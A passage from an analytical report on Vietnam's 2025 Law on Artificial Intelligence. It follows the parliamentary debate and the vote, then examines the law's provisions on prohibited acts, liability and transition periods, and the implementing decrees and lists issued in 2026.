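Nga's other main objection was that none of the 36 articles set out prohibited acts. She considered this a significant omission and proposed a new article to prevent misuse, protect human rights and keep competition fair. The bill did ban unacceptable-risk systems, but a ban on a type of system does not necessarily cover someone who uses a lawful image generator to defraud people. The bill also defined some of the banned systems by their use for acts that were already illegal, so readers had to consult other laws to find out what that part of the ban covered.

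The science committee wanted the bill to prohibit using AI to incite violence or division, harm national security or manipulate elections. It also wanted a ban on making or spreading fabricated content to defraud or insult people or to cause public confusion. The rule on fraud would have given victims of deepfakes a clear provision to rely on. "Division" and "public confusion" are much vaguer, and officials could apply them to political criticism as easily as to deception. The reports mention no deputy who raised this concern. By the time of the vote, the Ministry had given way on including prohibited acts, and Hung could tell the Assembly that they were in the text.

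Labelling caused less disagreement. The bill required labels on AI-made or AI-edited content that could lead people to mistake fake elements, or simulated people and events, for real ones. The requirement also covered AI-generated content in the media, advertising, propaganda and public information. The science committee supported labels for images, video, audio and text, partly because they would help the authorities trace violations. It wanted reasonable technical standards and exemptions, and suggested "invisible labels" for televisions, refrigerators and washing machines with built-in AI to keep costs down. In October, Lexcomm had also suggested invisible watermarks, but for AI-generated content rather than appliances.

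On liability, Hai noted that AI could repeat or amplify human mistakes but had no legal personality. Without clear rules, an accident could lead to a dispute between the provider, the deployer, the company that built the AI into a product, and the user. Foreign companies that supplied AI across borders would be especially hard to hold responsible. The committee therefore asked the drafters to divide responsibility among these parties and to distinguish deliberate violations, negligence, and failures caused by unforeseeable technical limits.

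This is hard to reconcile with strict liability, which does not depend on fault. The distinctions would still matter for fines, criminal cases and the division of costs between companies. But if unforeseeable technical failure also became a defence against victims' claims, strict liability would lose much of its value, because fault is hardest for victims to prove when nobody foresaw the failure.

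### Children, jobs and education

Lo Thi Luyen, a deputy from Dien Bien, noted that some countries set a minimum age of 13 for using AI, while others, including some of Vietnam's neighbours, had no limit. She cited media reports of children who befriended chatbots, followed them blindly or even "married" them, and asked the drafters to explain how the law would deal with this. The bill's ban on systems that exploit vulnerable groups did not really address her concern, because a child can become attached to a chatbot that nobody designed to exploit children. An age limit would at least cover that case, though it would be difficult to enforce.

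The science committee was also concerned about vulnerable people, mainly workers. It wanted the law to include principles for assessing AI's effects on employment, privacy, culture and ethics. It also wanted workers to get retraining and help finding new jobs where AI might cause mass layoffs or replace low-skilled workers. It is unclear from Ninh's account whether employers, AI suppliers or the state would pay. The proposal would have filled a gap, since businesses had said little about workers in their written submissions in October.

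Nga gave the bill credit for Article 24, on human resources, which covered AI education from general schools to universities and research. She suggested adding measures to attract Vietnamese and foreign experts to teaching and research, and to let people move more easily between universities and companies. Nam Anh reported that deputies wanted the drafters to clarify subjects including education, the protection of vulnerable groups and the effects on jobs.

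Hoan said the Assembly should approach AI in a spirit of "not being afraid but not being complacent". He asked the Government to study the deputies' proposals and make the bill consistent with existing law. The drafters had less than two weeks between the plenary debate on 27 November and the vote on 10 December.

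## The law adopted on 10 December 2025 and its effective date

Deputies voted on the AI Law on the afternoon of 10 December. Hạ Chi (2025) reported in *National Assembly approves Vietnam's first AI law* that 429 of the 434 deputies who took part voted in favour, and that the official result was 90.70%. The official percentage is a share of the Assembly's whole membership of 473, including absent deputies. Among those who took part, 98.8% voted in favour.

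Other votes that day confirm that the National Assembly had 473 members. VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported 432 votes (91.33%) for the intellectual property amendments and 437 votes (92.39%) for the revised Law on High Technology. Both percentages are correct only if the total is 473. A law on deposit insurance received 448 votes from 449 participating deputies. The State Bank of Vietnam (2025) reported this as 94.71% of participants, but it is 94.71% of the full membership.

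Thirty-nine members took no part in the AI vote, and five took part without voting in favour. Press accounts do not report whether those five voted against or abstained. Hạ Chi took the result as a sign of strong consensus on the need for the law, but it is weak evidence of that because the other laws mentioned here also won the support of at least 98% of participants.

The Assembly passed at least 29 other bills on the day it adopted the AI law. In *National Assembly adopts 35 bills and resolutions*, Kim Loan (2025) counted 30 bills and five resolutions, but the article appeared just after noon, before the AI vote, so the count may cover only the morning or the whole day's schedule. Some of the other bills also regulate AI. The revised Press Law sets conditions for journalists who use it, and the Law on Protection of State Secrets prohibits using it to violate state secrets. Deputies had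 complained in November that the AI bill overlapped with other laws, and now there were more laws to reconcile with it.

### The minister's closing report

Before the vote, Minister Nguyen Manh Hung reported on the revised bill. According to VietnamPlus, the drafters took the EU and South Korea as models for controlling high-risk systems and looked to Japan for ways to promote AI. They wanted to regulate the data that goes into a system, how people use the system, and accountability for the results.

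VietnamPlus also reported that the drafters had scrapped the National AI Committee. The Government would be responsible for oversight, and the Ministry would coordinate it. Only high-risk systems on a list from the Prime Minister would need a conformity assessment. The Prime Minister could update the list in "real time" without going back to the Assembly.

The law is less clear than the explanation of the list given to deputies. Article 9 defines a high-risk system by the harm it could do and does not mention a list, and Article 13 requires a conformity assessment for every high-risk system. On their own, these articles could cover a dangerous system that the Prime Minister had not listed. The explanation favours companies, because they can check a list more easily than they can predict how an official will judge "significant" harm.

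### Risk levels and prohibited acts

The law has eight chapters and 35 articles, one article fewer than the November bill. The original is the Vietnamese text from Quốc hội, and the Government's portal has a full English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Assembly's library holds two texts of the bill but does not date them separately, so press accounts of the November bill are the best guide to when each change was made.

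Article 9 of the law keeps the November bill's high, medium and low risk levels but drops the top level, "unacceptable" risk. The ban on systems at that level became part of a new list of prohibited acts in Article 7. Clause 2 of that article closely follows the November definition of an unacceptable-risk system.

The drafters made this change after 21 November, when the deputy Nguyen Thi Tuyet Nga objected that the bill had no article on prohibited acts.

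Article 7 is also broader than the old ban. It prohibits using or hijacking any AI system to break the law, even if the system is lawful. It prohibits using data to train or run AI in breach of the laws on data, privacy, intellectual property or cybersecurity. It also bans disabling human oversight, removing compulsory labels and using research as a cover for illegal acts.

The Assembly's science committee had wanted the law's bans to cover division, elections and public confusion, but Article 7 mentions none of these. Its closest provision bans fake content only when there is a risk of serious harm, which leaves officials less discretion.

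The law also omits the fifth draft's bans on social scoring and on facial recognition databases, which were already absent from accounts of the November bill. Building such a database is illegal only if it breaks another law, such as the one on personal data.

### What else the drafters removed

The National AI Committee was still in the bill when Nga questioned the need for it in November, so it was removed in the last three weeks before adoption. Her argument about streamlining the state is the most likely reason, although VietnamPlus' account of the closing report does not give one. Under Article 30, the Government manages AI as a whole and the Ministry is the lead agency, while other ministries and the provinces are responsible for their own areas.

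The law sets no special duties for general-purpose AI models and mentions them only as a technology that the state should develop. The drafters did not add the rules on foundation models and platforms that the science committee had requested, and it is unclear when they removed the last of the duties in earlier drafts. Developers must still fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and a company that offers a chatbot under its own name has the same duties as any other provider. The fifth draft would have given a Vietnamese company that builds a product on someone else's model the right to technical documents, but the law does not.

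The law also dropped the maximum fines in the November bill. Article 29 gives no amounts and leaves the Government to set fines, so the drafters had removed the fine based on revenue for the second time in about ten weeks.

Several other changes are harder to date:

- **Insurance:** Article 14 encourages providers and deployers to take out liability insurance. The fifth draft had made it compulsory for high-risk systems.
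- **Explanations:** the fifth draft let people ask for an explanation of a high-risk system's decision about them. Under Article 14, they are entitled only to general information about what the system does, how it works and what its risks are.
- **Foreign providers:** a foreign provider of a high-risk system needs a contact point in Vietnam. It needs a commercial presence or an authorised representative only if an outside body must certify the system before use. The fifth draft had required a legal entity or agent for all high-risk systems.
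- **Internal research:** the fifth draft exempted training, research and testing inside an organisation, but the law has no such exemption. The drafters probably dropped it after 17 November, when the science committee asked for rules on this work. The effect is limited because most duties begin only when a provider puts a system into use.

The law sets no minimum age for using AI and includes no promise to retrain workers who lose their jobs to it, although both were requested during the debate. Article 23, on human resources, covers teaching AI skills and attracting specialists.

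*First-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence approved*, the official announcement by Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology (2025), made the law sound broader than it is. It said the law addressed the responsibilities of cross-border AI platforms, but no article deals with platforms as such. It also described the sandbox as letting companies escape "certain legal liabilities". Article 21 lets the authorities reduce or waive duties under the AI Law after a trial. It does not release anyone from paying for damage, though it refers to the law on science, technology and innovation for the general sandbox rules.

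### Who pays when AI causes damage

Under Article 29, anyone who breaks the law and causes damage must pay compensation under ordinary civil law. If a high-risk system causes damage even though it was managed and used properly, the deployer must still compensate the victim. The deployer can recover the money from the provider or developer only if they have agreed to this.

If a hospital uses a high-risk system to read scans and the system misses a tumour, the hospital must pay for the harm to the patient, even if its staff followed all the instructions and it made no mistake. The hospital probably cannot examine how the system works, and it bears the whole cost unless its contract with the supplier provides for reimbursement. This is convenient for the patient, who can claim from the hospital without working out which company was at fault, but it is much harder on a small clinic that has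 no power to negotiate with a large supplier.

The deployer has few defences. It does not have to pay if the victim deliberately caused all the damage or, in most cases, if the cause was force majeure or an emergency. A hacker who takes over the system is liable, and a deployer or provider shares the liability if its fault let the hacker in.

Careful compliance is not a defence under the law, although it would have been under the fifth draft. An unforeseeable technical failure is not a defence either, although the science committee had asked the drafters to treat such failures separately. The November bill already imposed strict liability, apparently with the same exemptions, but the rule that the deployer pays first does not appear in accounts of that bill, so the drafters may have added it later.

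Article 29 also seems to leave a gap when a person uses a high-risk system privately. That person is not a deployer, because a deployer uses AI in professional or commercial work. If the system causes damage without any violation, the article does not identify anyone who must pay, and the victim would have to rely on general civil law.

### When the law applies

Under Article 34, the law took effect on 1 March 2026. Article 35 gives providers and deployers more time for systems that were already in operation, with 18 months for those in health, education and finance and 12 months for all others. Baker McKenzie calculated that these periods end on 1 September 2027 and 1 March 2027, respectively.

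For example, a hospital that was already using a diagnostic system in February 2026 has until 1 September 2027 to comply, and a shop that was already using a chatbot then has until 1 March 2027. A shop that put a new chatbot into use on 2 March 2026 got no extra time.

The length of the grace period depends on the field, not the level of risk. A hospital's simple appointment chatbot presumably gets 18 months, while a high-risk system that controls traffic gets only 12. The authorities can suspend or shut down an existing system during the grace period if they find it could cause serious damage. Since Article 35 postpones compliance duties, the bans in Article 7 probably applied to everyone from the first day.

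This timetable is stricter than the fifth draft's, which delayed the bans and the high-risk duties even for new systems. FPT Software had asked for a transition of 12 to 18 months, the range the Assembly adopted, but it is unclear when the drafters chose these periods or whether the company influenced their choice.

Article 33 repeals Chapter IV of the Digital Technology Industry Law and four related provisions elsewhere in that law. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the industry law took effect on 1 January 2026. The repeal came into force with the rest of the AI Law on 1 March, so Vietnam's first statutory rules on AI were in force for 59 days.

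### The decrees and decisions of 2026

Companies could not tell from the law alone exactly what they had to do. *National Artificial Intelligence Development Fund to be established* (Doan Yen, 2026) describes Decision 367, the Government's plan for implementing the law. The plan called for a general implementing decree, a decree on the development fund, and two lists from the Prime Minister, one of high-risk systems and one of datasets for AI development. The Ministry also had to write an ethics framework, update the national AI strategy and build an online portal for companies to deal with the authorities.

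None of these was ready when the law took effect on 1 March 2026. The plan was late too. VietnamPlus dated it 3 March, after the plan's own February deadline for the high-risk list and, apparently, for the dataset list and the two decrees.

The general decree, Decree 142, came first. The Ministry opened a consultation on 9 February, and the decree was adopted on 30 April and took effect the next day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Decree implementing Law on Artificial Intelligence including AI authority governance* (2026). Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) explains that providers of medium-risk and high-risk systems must prepare a file on the system's purpose, users, main data and risk controls. They generally do not have to hand over source code or raw training data. If the system uses personal data, they can reuse the assessment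 that data protection law already requires.

The decree also gave providers and deployers 72 hours to make a first report on an urgent serious incident and five working days for other serious incidents, with a follow-up report due within 15 days. Office tools, systems for internal use, AI in games or films and some other systems can stay out of the medium and high risk levels, which relieved many companies of paperwork. The decree did not settle how the local-presence rule applies to foreign companies that supply AI from abroad.

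A more basic problem was the delay in launching the portal. Since 1 March, Article 10 had required providers to notify the Ministry through it before putting a new medium-risk or high-risk system into use. When Tilleke & Gibbins wrote on 5 June, the portal did not exist and the authorities had not announced a formal alternative, even though Decree 142 contained transitional rules for the delay. The Ministry launched the portal on 28 August, together with the national database of AI systems, according to Viet Nam News' *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence announced* (2026). Companies with new systems therefore had no clear way to notify the Ministry for almost six months.

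The Prime Minister did not issue the list of high-risk systems, Decision 33, until 30 June, and it applies from 15 August (Tilleke & Gibbins, *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026). It covers 46 systems, most of them in transport (Viet Nam News, *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems*, 2026). The other fields are education, health care, banking, justice, and ethnic and religious affairs (Thuy Dung, *Gov't promulgates list of high-risk artificial intelligence systems*, 2026). In education, the list includes systems that automatically test, evaluate and rank learners.

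The fields do not include employment, although Hạ Chi had named labour in December as an area where AI could be high-risk. A system that ranks job applicants may therefore be exempt from the high-risk duties that apply to one that ranks pupils. If this was an oversight, the Prime Minister can correct it quickly, because changing the list does not require an Assembly vote.

The national AI strategy, which Hung had promised for the end of 2025, followed on 28 August, the same day as the portal. It repeats Resolution 57's regional ranking goal for 2030 and adds that all public employees should use AI at work every week by then. The dataset list and the ethics framework were still to come in March, according to VOV's *Vietnam to establish national AI development fund*.

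The fund has had the most difficult start. Under Article 22, the Government is to establish a non-profit state fund outside the budget. The fund can accept the risk that research will fail, and can spend money without waiting for the next budget year. Deputies had asked for clearer rules on it, and the article requires it not to duplicate other state funds. In April 2026 the Ministry was drafting a decree for a fund of US$1.2 billion, as Hạ Chi (2026) reported in *Vietnam plans $1.2 bln National AI Development Fund*.

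Two months later the Ministry wanted to drop the fund. Vân Trường (2026), in *Do not establish new artificial intelligence funds, take advantage of existing funds*, reported on a government meeting on 17 June where Deputy Prime Minister Ho Quoc Dung agreed that the Ministry should consult the Government again about not creating a new fund. He told the Ministry to study how existing funds could take on the work. Using existing funds would avoid creating another institution with its own staff and rules, but it is hard to reconcile with Article 22, which the Assembly had passed only six months earlier. If the Government abandons the fund, the Assembly will probably have to amend the law.
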